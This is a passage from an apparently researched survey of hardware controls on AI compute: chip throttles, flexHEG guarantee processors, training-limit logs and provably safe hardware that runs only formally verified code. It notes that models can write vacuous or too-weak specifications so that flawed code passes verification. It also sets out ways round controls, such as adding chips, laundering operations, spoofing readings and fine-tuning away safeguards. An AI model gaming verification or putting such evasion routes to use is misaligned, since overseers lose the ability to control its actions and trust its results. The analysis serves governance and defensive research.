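Slowing a chip helps most against harm that takes many steps. If an agent needs ten days to work its way through a company's network, a fivefold slowdown gives the defenders up to 40 more days to find it. The real gain is smaller because the slowdown doesn't affect the time agents spend running programs and waiting for other computers. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the agents it tested spent 71 to 98 per cent of their time running the model. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the share was only 40 to 45 per cent, partly because the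 measurement included the time to start each agent. A fivefold slowdown makes a task take 4.9 times as long if the model accounts for 98 per cent of the time (0.02 + 5 × 0.98), but only 2.6 times as long if it accounts for 40 per cent.

A throttle also falls short of what some emergency planners want. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes containment as ending a system's capacity to operate freely, and a slowed system can still operate freely. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the case for switching an AI off assumes people can spot the danger in time, find the machines involved and stop them without creating a greater hazard. A throttle depends just as much on the first two, but it is less likely to create a new hazard, for example when a hospital relies on the system. It therefore makes most sense as a first response, followed by a full stop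 if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

An operator can cancel the slowdown by adding chips. A thousand chips slowed fivefold do the work of 200, so adding either 800 full-speed chips or 4,000 throttled ones restores the original output. More efficient algorithms can have the same effect. Extra chips help most with work that splits easily, such as searching thousands of programs for security flaws. They help less with a long chain of reasoning, because each step has to wait for the previous one, although spreading the model over more chips can speed up each step somewhat.

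Because a model could be run on extra chips, whoever orders a throttle would need to know every place where the model is running and prevent it from moving to older chips that don't have the controls. The Princeton study doesn't discuss extra chips.

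## A second processor that enforces rules on the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would pair each AI chip with a smaller guarantee processor that checks the chip's work against a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A secure enclosure around both would resist tampering or reveal it. A throttle or an off-switch alone cannot enforce such rules, because it works the same way whatever the chip is computing.

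ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on the idea, all dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. A second report, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses treaties.

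The idea came from David Dalrymple, a co-author of the overview. He originally imagined a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without reporting to anyone. The overview concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least at first. Nobody can yet define most safety properties precisely enough for a processor to check, and nobody could justify relying completely on such a device before it had been widely used. In the broader version, the guarantee processor can either enforce rules or sign statements about what the chip has done. The owner can show these statements to a regulator or a rival state.

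### The processor and its enclosure

The guarantee processor should be small and simple, with a public design that outsiders can compare with the finished product. It needs only a fraction of the AI chip's computing power, because it can recheck a random sample of the chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest enough capacity to repeat the work of one of the 192 cores on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If an operator falsified 1,000 operations, a processor that rechecked one operation in 192 would have a 99.5 per cent chance of catching at least one.

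In one design for the enclosure, a mesh of fine wires runs through the walls, and drilling through it changes its electrical resistance. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and abnormal voltages, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. If a sensor detects an intrusion, the enclosure erases the secret keys inside and could also destroy the chip with a voltage surge. The tamper detector is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

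Cooling makes the enclosure harder to build. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry the heat through a wall meant to keep attackers out. One proposal is to pass the air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool. The sensors can check the foam's exact shape by radio.

An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop than one around each chip. But an attacker who got through it would reach many chips at once, and technicians could not replace a faulty part without opening it. Operators could seal in some spare chips to allow for failures.

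### Where the data passes

Petrie and Aarne's strongest design places a component called an interlock on the only path into and out of the AI chip. Data would pass through it as follows:

1. Encrypted data arrives at the interlock, which decrypts it and confirms which device sent it.
2. The guarantee processor reads some or all of the data and records what the rules require.
3. The data continues to the AI chip, which does its calculation and returns the result to the interlock.
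4. The guarantee processor updates its records and checks the rules again.
5. If the result complies, the interlock encrypts it so that only approved devices can read it, and sends it on. Otherwise, the result stays inside.

The guarantee processor can therefore monitor what the chip receives, what it sends and which devices it communicates with. It can block any of this traffic, and a chip that receives no new instructions or data soon runs out of work. The design doesn't depend on the chip's internal circuits, which makes it easier to adapt to new chips.

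The interlock has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption for an Nvidia H100 at three possible locations, assuming about 75 operations per byte:

| Traffic through the interlock | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Between neighbouring chips | 900 GB | 3% |
| Between the chip and the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

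They favour the last location, because a modified network card could enforce the rules and operators can already swap these cards. Amazon uses its own network cards as a security boundary.

However, an AI chip also receives instructions from the server's main processor and exchanges data directly with neighbouring chips, bypassing the network card. To monitor that traffic, the guarantee processor would have to read the chip's memory from outside, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings. Sealing the entire rack, including the main processors, would make the network cards the only route in and out, but would also make maintenance harder.

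### Firmware, retrofitted or built in

Developers could add a guarantee processor in three ways:

| Version | Main strength | Main weakness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Runs on processors already inside the AI chip | Depends on the chip's existing physical security, and the manufacturer must sign the update | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Retrofitted part | Works with existing chips and can have a fully public design | Easier to disconnect from the chip | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
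| Built into new chips | Best access to data and hardest to remove | Requires the manufacturer's help and years of preparation | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The last estimate adds the one to four years needed to change all the leading chip designs to the 2.7 to 3.9 years older chips would then take to become too slow for frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for this decade. Even if every manufacturer had started work when their report appeared, built-in versions would not have displaced the older chips until sometime between the end of 2028 and early 2033. A 2027 deployment therefore had to rely on firmware or retrofitting, which are easier to attack.

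### A limit on training, step by step

Suppose a treaty limits the training of any one model to 10^26 operations, meaning additions and multiplications. Reaching the limit would take 100,000 H100s about a month at 40 per cent of their peak speed. No single guarantee processor can enforce this limit, because each AI chip in the cluster does only a small part of the work. The processors have to identify each other and share their operation counts.

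They set up a secure cluster like this:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to. It can use a stored table or ask an outside authority, which may refuse.
3. Each processor generates a random session key, which it will use to encrypt everything it sends.
4. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
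5. The recipients decrypt the key and use it to read the data that follows.

A device outside the cluster can't read any of the data. But each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because separate keys would slow down messages to many chips. An attacker who breaks into one device can therefore impersonate the devices that send to it and read everything they transmit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign their past messages with their private keys, which would expose impersonation but not eavesdropping.

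Each processor then keeps a log of how many operations each chip has contributed, and attaches it to every message. When a log arrives, the recipient compares it with its own and keeps the higher number for each chip. With two chips and small numbers, it works like this:

| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
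| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Chip A's log now correctly adds up to 3,000. If the chips kept only a single total, A would add the 3,000 from B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. The log for a million chips takes about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large cluster exchange.

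This assumes that each processor can measure the work of its own chip. It could read the chip's performance counters, examine the code, or estimate the work from power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates existing counters as the weakest option against a determined opponent, because firmware can access them and manufacturers designed them for debugging.

An operator could also try to launder operations by training a model up to the limit, saving it outside the cluster and bringing it back disguised as training data, so that the new log left out the earlier work. To prevent this, the processor could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has inspected it or its hash has been on record for at least three months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations would then take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine gaps between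 them, so the minimum delay is 27 months, which is still a serious obstacle. The drawback is that honest developers would also have to wait three months to use new data or let an auditor see it.

### What the limit would miss

The treaty is presumably meant to prevent dangerous models, but its rule counts operations. That count becomes a less reliable measure of danger as training methods improve, because developers can build a more capable model each year with the same number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a model can become more capable by computing for longer when it answers, which a training limit doesn't cover. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little extra training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. A developer could use it to remove a model's safeguards while adding little to the count.

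The log can also miscount the operations themselves. Suppose 1,000 chips each generate an attempted solution to a training problem, and only the chip that succeeds sends anything back. The log then omits the other 999 attempts, though they were part of the computation used for training. Petrie and Aarne mention this exception in a footnote. The log can overcount too. If a chip has been used for a month to answer customers' questions, the log counts those irrelevant operations toward any training run the chip joins, unless the operator restarts it first.

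Still, a limit on operations is one of the easier rules to enforce. A rule against a particular training method could require a record of every calculation. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 KB per chip per second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB of records a second, too much for each device to keep a copy. Some rules are impossible to check on the chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for security flaws, where the processor can't determine whether the user wants to fix or exploit them.

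### Rules that can change

Because mistakes like these are likely, flexHEG lets its overseers update the rules. A guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it, for example five states out of seven. A small change to a number could need fewer signatures than a new rule.

An operator who dislikes an update could choose not to install it. To prevent this, the processor could require a regularly renewed licence, like the one in the off-switch design, that specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. If licences last three months, an operator can keep using a loophole for up to three months after the overseers issue a fix. Shorter licences would bring fixes into force sooner but give operators more work.

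Updates also create a new way to attack the system, because anyone who controls the required signatures can change the rules. An update can change who may sign later updates, so five of the seven states could remove the other two from the list, and the processors would accept the change as valid.

Dalrymple's original plan guarded against such changes with permanent limits on future rules. For example, no update could ever make a chip report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could include these limits, because someone would have to define "backdoor" or "phoning home" in a formal language and write firmware that nobody could ever correct.

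Another option is to guarantee a minimum that no update can take away, such as permission to run at reduced speed. A tiny minimum would protect nobody, but raising it weakens the rules. Any security flaw in the guarantee would also be hard to fix, because the overseers could not force anyone to install a repair.

Petrie and colleagues think the best way to preserve the spirit of the original plan is to use flexHEG only for verification, with no forced updates. The owner could then refuse new rules, but outsiders would know which version each signed statement referred to. However, flexHEG could no longer stop a violation as it happens.

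### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

The enclosure must also be stronger if the rules need enforcement. According to Petrie and Aarne, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking what chips have done, because inspectors who find a broken seal stop trusting statements from that device. To enforce a rule about future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker gets in. Otherwise, an operator who doesn't mind getting caught could open the enclosure and keep using the chip.

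*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. It divides attackers into three groups:

- Companies that want to avoid costs or reporting would mostly attack software and firmware. Existing protections can, in principle, deal with these attacks.
- Well-funded groups outside government could also disturb a chip's voltage or work out its secrets from its power use.
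- States could also edit or probe individual chips in specialised laboratories, or sabotage them during manufacturing.

The protection only has to deter companies and private groups through cost, and states through the risk of detection. This approach follows that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of noticing.

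This standard is sensible for a treaty whose members would react to a violation in time, but poor if a single forbidden training run could do irreversible damage. Full tamper-proofing may not be available anyway. In April 2025 only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under the US government's standard for tamper-responsive security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could.

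### Prototypes and money in 2026

The same taxonomy, from April 2026, rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. It rates flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. On-chip operation counting and hardware off-switches have the same rating. Requiring several states to cryptographically approve each large training run is rated speculative.

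These are among the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most. A national regulator can manage with tools that exist today, such as cloud companies' billing records and their power to suspend customers. Some tools that suit treaties are also ready now, including on-site inspections. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, so secret government projects could be further ahead.

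The paper estimates that the least mature mechanisms will take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. They also depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, because rules are much harder to impose on many manufacturers. The paper projects that this leverage will fade between about 2032 and 2036, which leaves little time to get the mechanisms in place.

Progress has been slower than early supporters hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) forecast "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one partial prototype, which measures a chip's power use in fine detail. A year later, the taxonomy reported that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks. Cankaya and colleagues cite work from 2026 on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, so researchers are working on at least one of the missing parts.

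Most of the known funding is philanthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a round of grants for flexHEG, with money from Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and enclosures, and for attempts to break them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them.

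In November 2026 AMD introduced tamper-resistant chips with a second layer of silicon that covers the back and contains sensors. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, reports that the chips won't start if someone removes or tampers with this layer. These are specialised chips for customers such as defence and finance companies, not the GPUs that train large models, but they show that tamper protection has a commercial market.

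Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, which has 15 employees, raised $13 million the same month. Lucid uses hardware attestation, without a guarantee processor, to prove where a model ran, which is one of flexHEG's simpler uses.

### Verification without revealing secrets

The best argument for flexHEG is that it could let rivals check each other without sharing secrets. Two states might both accept a limit on training but refuse to show each other their code, data or models. The guarantee processors could combine their detailed logs into one signed statement, such as "training this model took fewer than 10^26 operations". They could also account for every operation a data centre could have performed during the year, to show that it hosted no secret training run.

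In theory, zero-knowledge proofs could do the same without special hardware. They prove cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly funded research programme on the hardware instead, partly because such proofs remain "egregiously expensive" for AI.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) sees flexHEG as an alternative to restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download. Countries without large AI companies could keep using these models while the chips enforced the safeguards. But Gomes notes that small models now run on ordinary consumer hardware, which would have no guarantee processor.

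Rival states would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own, and that the device could lock if the two disagree. In their example, this raises the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Neither side could then hide a violation, but either could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. With three processors and a majority vote, no single supplier could do this, but the two sides would have to agree on who makes the third.

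### Surveillance and chips already sold

A processor that reads everything entering and leaving an AI chip is also well suited to surveillance. The specification Dalrymple described in the talk *flexHEG* (2025) rules out covert surveillance channels, and a public design would help outsiders check for them. But an update could openly expand what the processor reports. Petrie and colleagues reply that a verification-only system gives states no new power to coerce anyone. This is convincing only if owners can refuse updates and keep using their chips, and a government could make refusal illegal. Early versions would also need physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

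FlexHEG does not constrain chips that lack a guarantee processor. To deal with these, Aarne and Petrie propose registering existing AI chips, monitoring the factories that make new ones and relying on intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Old chips matter less as newer ones outnumber them, but more efficient training methods make a hidden stock of old chips more useful.

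Some researchers would therefore monitor the data centre without modifying its chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that operators could add to existing hardware, in principle using only off-the-shelf parts. The proposal relies on guards and inspections to ensure that the equipment is installed correctly. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose also work with existing chips. Such systems could be ready years before built-in flexHEG, but the taps only let an auditor check traffic afterwards, so they can't stop a forbidden training run in progress.

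## Hardware that runs only programs proved safe

FlexHEG would check a chip's work against a set of rules while the chip is running. A more ambitious proposal would have hardware refuse to start any program without a mathematical proof that it obeys the rules. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the strongest version of this idea, applying it to drones, DNA synthesis machines and nuclear weapons as well as AI chips. Its subtitle calls the approach "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

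### Proving a speed limit

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can therefore check the proof without understanding what it is about.

Suppose a delivery robot must never go faster than 10 metres per second. Its motor can add at most 2 metres per second of speed every second. Ten times a second, a controller reads the speed and applies one rule: if the speed is 9.8 or less, the motor may run until the next reading, and otherwise it stays off. The proof goes like this:

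1. The robot starts at speed 0, which is within the limit.
2. Suppose it is within the limit at some reading. If its speed is 9.8 or less, the motor can add at most 0.2 before the next reading, so the speed can't pass 10.
3. If its speed is between 9.8 and 10, the motor is off, so the speed doesn't rise.
4. In both cases the robot is still within the limit at the next reading, where the same reasoning applies again.

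A tester could try only some journeys, but the proof covers all of them. It also takes a lot for granted:

- The speedometer is exact.
- The motor is no stronger than its data sheet claims.
- The robot never speeds up with its motor off.
- The controller never misses a reading.
- The chip and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, work correctly.

If the speedometer reads 0.3 too low, the motor can still be running at a true speed of 10.1 and push the robot to 10.3. An engineer could lower the threshold to 9.5, but the new proof would hold only if the error never exceeded 0.3. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity adds about half a metre per second to the robot's speed every second, even with the motor off, so a robot without brakes soon exceeds the limit. The original proof contains no mistake, but it assumes flat ground and perfect instruments.

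### Programs that arrive with a proof

Proof-carrying code is a program packaged with a proof that it obeys certain rules. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run Time Checking*, proposed it in 1996 so that an operating system could safely run code from strangers:

1. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may use.
2. The programmer supplies the program and a proof that it follows the policy.
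3. The operating system checks the proof against the program.
4. If the proof is valid, the program runs at full speed with no further checks. If not, the operating system rejects it.

For small programs that filter network traffic, checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and happened only once. It required no cryptography and no trust in the programmer. Unlike attestation, a proof can show that a program follows the rules.

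Provably compliant hardware would build the same check into the machine, so a GPU could run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's specification. Tegmark and Omohundro also describe "provable contracts", which are rules that a secure device checks before it takes a physical action, and "meta-contracts", which limit how anyone may change those rules. *Provably safe systems* also suggests AI programs that expire on a set date, work only in certain places or need a steady supply of digital tokens, much like the licences in the off-switch design.

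The plan depends on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. If a proof is a string of 40 binary symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates (2^40). If the problem splits into two halves of 20 symbols each, there are only about 2 million (2^20 + 2^20), so breaking a large program into small parts makes the search much shorter. A computer checks a finished proof by reading through it. One checker, Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both the program and the proof, as long as they trust the checker.

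### What no intelligence can do

Tegmark and Omohundro's central argument is that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". Even an AI that could deceive its trainers or find a bug that everyone else missed can't find a valid proof of a false statement. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from the same year, Tegmark (2023) said he meant "provable" in the strong sense that the laws of physics rule the harm out. Unlike safety through training, such a guarantee wouldn't depend on the AI's goals.

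The argument is sound for mathematics, provided the axioms are consistent, but it is weaker for hardware. Location checks on chips can rely on the physical law that no signal travels faster than light. Blocking unproved programs relies instead on a circuit that somebody designed, manufactured and guarded. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantees of compliant hardware to laws of physics for software, but the comparison holds only while the circuit is intact and matches its design.

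They also argue that proof is necessary. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find a way to do so.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the proof. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof that checked them one by one would be too long to complete. The speed limit has a short proof because one simple rule covers every case. When a search for a proof fails, the system may be unsafe, or the proof may be too long to find.

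A standard objection to the whole field is that no method can settle such questions for every possible program. Omohundro replied in an online discussion that this isn't necessary, because engineers can design programs to be easy to verify and the hardware can refuse the rest. This is a good reply, although the hardware would then refuse many safe programs too.

### Where the model differs from the world

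The robot's proof failed on a hill because its model of the world had no hills. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of the proposal, argues that every proof about a physical machine has this problem. Its example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and the essay attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 per cent to about 40.

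A buyer may also be unable to tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention a chip attack in which a rare instruction slowly charges a hidden capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic describes only zeros and ones, so it wouldn't cover an extra capacitor. They list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

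Omohundro responds to such criticism that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions, and that engineers have formal models of their fields. A proof also doesn't need to simulate every moment. If someone pulls a weight on a spring 10 centimetres from its resting point and lets go, conservation of energy shows that it will never move further than that from it.

One critic responded that people can know the laws without being able to calculate with them. Nobody can use particle physics alone to work out in detail how water freezes, so engineers rely on measurements and on approximations that suit particular conditions. An attacker can look for conditions in which an approximation fails. The spring is an easy case because a single quantity, its energy, limits everything it can do, and no such simple limit applies to a chip in the hands of a well-equipped attacker.

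The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the same family of proposals, objects that the proposals only move the safety problem around, because someone still has to show that the model of the world is accurate. The speaker would rather study the specific threats directly.

### Rules that are hard to write down

Even with a perfect model of the world, the specification has to state what counts as harm. For example, if it only limits a robot's speed, the robot can hit a pedestrian and still meet the specification.

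DNA synthesis is the most disputed case. Tegmark and Omohundro describe AI systems that would release a biochemical design only if it was "provably safe for humans". *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that this would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on the essay objected that other versions of the proposal are narrower, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That version seems feasible, because a machine can compare each order with a list of those pathogens and a proof can show that it never skips the comparison. However, this check would miss a newly designed virus, which wouldn't be on the list.

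Software that affects other software raises a similar problem. A program can follow every rule about its own memory and still send an ordinary-looking message that crashes a hospital's database by triggering a bug nobody knows about. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every machine the message might reach.

Omohundro accepts that choosing the rules is hard and thinks it should be one of humanity's main tasks for the next decade. But he believes coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that people could start by translating existing rules, such as those for biohazard laboratories, into a form that machines can check. *Provably safe systems* adds that cybersecurity would benefit long before anyone can define "Don't harm humans". One of its examples is a rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. This would stop many attacks, but not a thief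 who tricks an employee into revealing a password, because the thief would then have valid credentials.

### Turning what a network knows into code

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which are very hard to prove anything about. A large language model contains billions of numbers, and no one can identify which of them make it refuse a request. Researchers have proved limits on the behaviour of small networks, but Omohundro agrees that their methods are unlikely to be practical for language models.

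He and Tegmark therefore expect that the programs people deploy will mostly not be neural networks. In their plan, a network learns a task, AI turns what the network learned into ordinary code with a proof, and only that code runs on the protected hardware. They argue that this needn't reduce performance. Networks are good at learning because training can adjust their numbers a little at a time and measure whether the result improves, which doesn't work with the text of a program. Once a network has found a good method, an ordinary program may be able to carry it out just as fast.

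The code could come from the network itself, if it can describe what it knows, or from a second AI that studies the network's internal workings. The paper acknowledges that a network might need to be about as intelligent as a human to describe its own knowledge this way, and by then the danger may already have arrived.

Tegmark developed the idea in a November 2025 talk. He argued that if a person discovers a better way to steer a rocket, we ask for the method in code and check it rather than put the person in the pilot's seat. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can become code. For example, people can write down some of what they know, while cats can't write down any of it.

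The conjecture is plausible for rocket guidance or sorting a list, where a compact method exists and people can state what a correct result is. It is less convincing for tasks like recognising a dog in a photograph. Nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a dog, and the best description available is a trained network. Using that network as the specification would require the extracted program to reproduce the network's mistakes.

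Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a blog post that finds the strategy plausible, points out that developers have to run a new network to train it, before they can prove anything about it. Hardware that blocked all unproved programs would therefore block the training of new networks, unless a proof showed that nothing harmful could get out during training.

Omohundro also suggests leaving the network as it is and putting a small program, proved safe, between it and the outside world. The speed controller could do this for a robot that a neural network steers. The network could request any speed, but the controller would control whether the motor ran. This avoids having to prove anything about the network, but it only works for harms that a small program can detect.

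### AI-written proofs

When *Provably safe systems* appeared, proofs about software took so much work that few companies used them. The paper's plan relied on AI to produce them with little work, and that part of the plan has gone well.

In his 2025 talk, Tegmark reported results for "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes the program and the proof. AI succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, three languages used for verified software. On the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification, success had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

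The figures come from a test set of 12,504 specifications assembled in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) points out that scores in different languages aren't directly comparable when the tasks differ, so the figures don't show that Lean is three times as hard as Dafny.

Results from the first half of 2026 varied widely. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. The best model wrote working code for 97.5 per cent of them, but a correct specification for only 57 per cent and a proof for 14 per cent. When it had to produce all three from a plain-English description, it succeeded on 7 per cent. By contrast, *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reported success rates of 90.91 and 81.82 per cent for two open-weight models in Dafny, at a tiny fraction of the cost of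 human experts. Those figures match 10/11 and 9/11, so the test may have covered very few problems.

By October, AI was proving properties of software that people use every day. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs.

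OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how software converted each existing test into a specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program crash. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

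These proofs cover versions of the libraries compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for x86, a much more common type. The proof covers everything a complete Linux program does, and human experts guided the AI models that helped produce it. Because the proof is about the machine instructions themselves, it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

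A shortage of proofs is therefore no longer a strong objection to the plan, at least for ordinary software whose rules are easy to state, but none of these results is a proof about a large neural network.

### Checking the checker

The plan also assumes that the checker is simple and correct. Lean's checker had flaws of a kind that could let a false proof through, and AI agents were good at finding them. In response, Lean now comes with several independent checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them, as Lean's creator describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026).

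Claude wrote one of the new checkers, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it is logically consistent. This breaks Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI may write "the code and proof, but not the proof-checker". The risk seems small, because Lean's official checker has verified the proof and a copy translated into another language guards against compiler bugs. This still assumes, among other things, that the underlying set theory is consistent and that the compilers don't share a fault.

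Checking also takes more computing resources than a 300-line program suggests. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the writer of the mathematics blog Xena to examine it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the writer's own computer ran out of memory and that Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines.

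A small circuit on an AI chip could not check a proof of that size. A separate computer would probably have to check the proof and send the chip a signed approval. The chip would then depend on the signature being hard to forge, an assumption that Necula and Lee's original scheme didn't need.

### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) makes the general point that a specification can be correctly written and still express the wrong relation.

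Experts make such mistakes too. In an example from Xena, a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the proof checker will accept its proof.

Long statements are harder to check by eye. An AI system at the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. Just stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A reader can also mistake what a proof covers. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

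The best model in *VeriContest* wrote correct specifications only 57 per cent of the time, and later work found the same weakness. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) asked models to write their own specifications and then programs that met them. In one set-up, 71 of Kimi-K2.7-Code's 100 C programs passed the verifier, but only 21 of those also had a specification that covered everything the user had asked for. In Python, 82 passed and 73 of those had a complete specification, so the gap depends heavily on the language. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for reporting only the share of programs that pass.

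Showing a model existing code can make the specification it writes worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when the code contains a mistake, models may write a specification that is too weak to expose the mistake or that treats it as intended. Better prompts didn't fully solve this. If the same AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, a valid proof shows only that the program meets the AI's own specification.

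Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to stay in charge of specifications, with help from AI. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that specification is now the bottleneck, because proofs have become easier to produce while people still have to choose what to prove. One way to reduce the work is to write fewer but more powerful rules. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen rule about a program's data can replace hundreds of rules about its individual functions, which makes it realistic for a person to read the whole specification.

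Written standards also help. Anthropic's crash proofs would hold even for a decompression program that always returned an empty file. But Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows its published standard, which specifies what the output must be.

Few AI behaviours have a published standard, but some of the other hardware safeguards could have a very short one. For example, the licence checker in Petrie's off-switch must never add to its allowance without a valid signature on the current nonce. A person could read that rule in a minute, and AI could probably prove that the circuit design meets it. The proof would still assume that the finished chip matches the design and that nobody can tamper with the chip.

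## Physical attacks on the trusted hardware in use today

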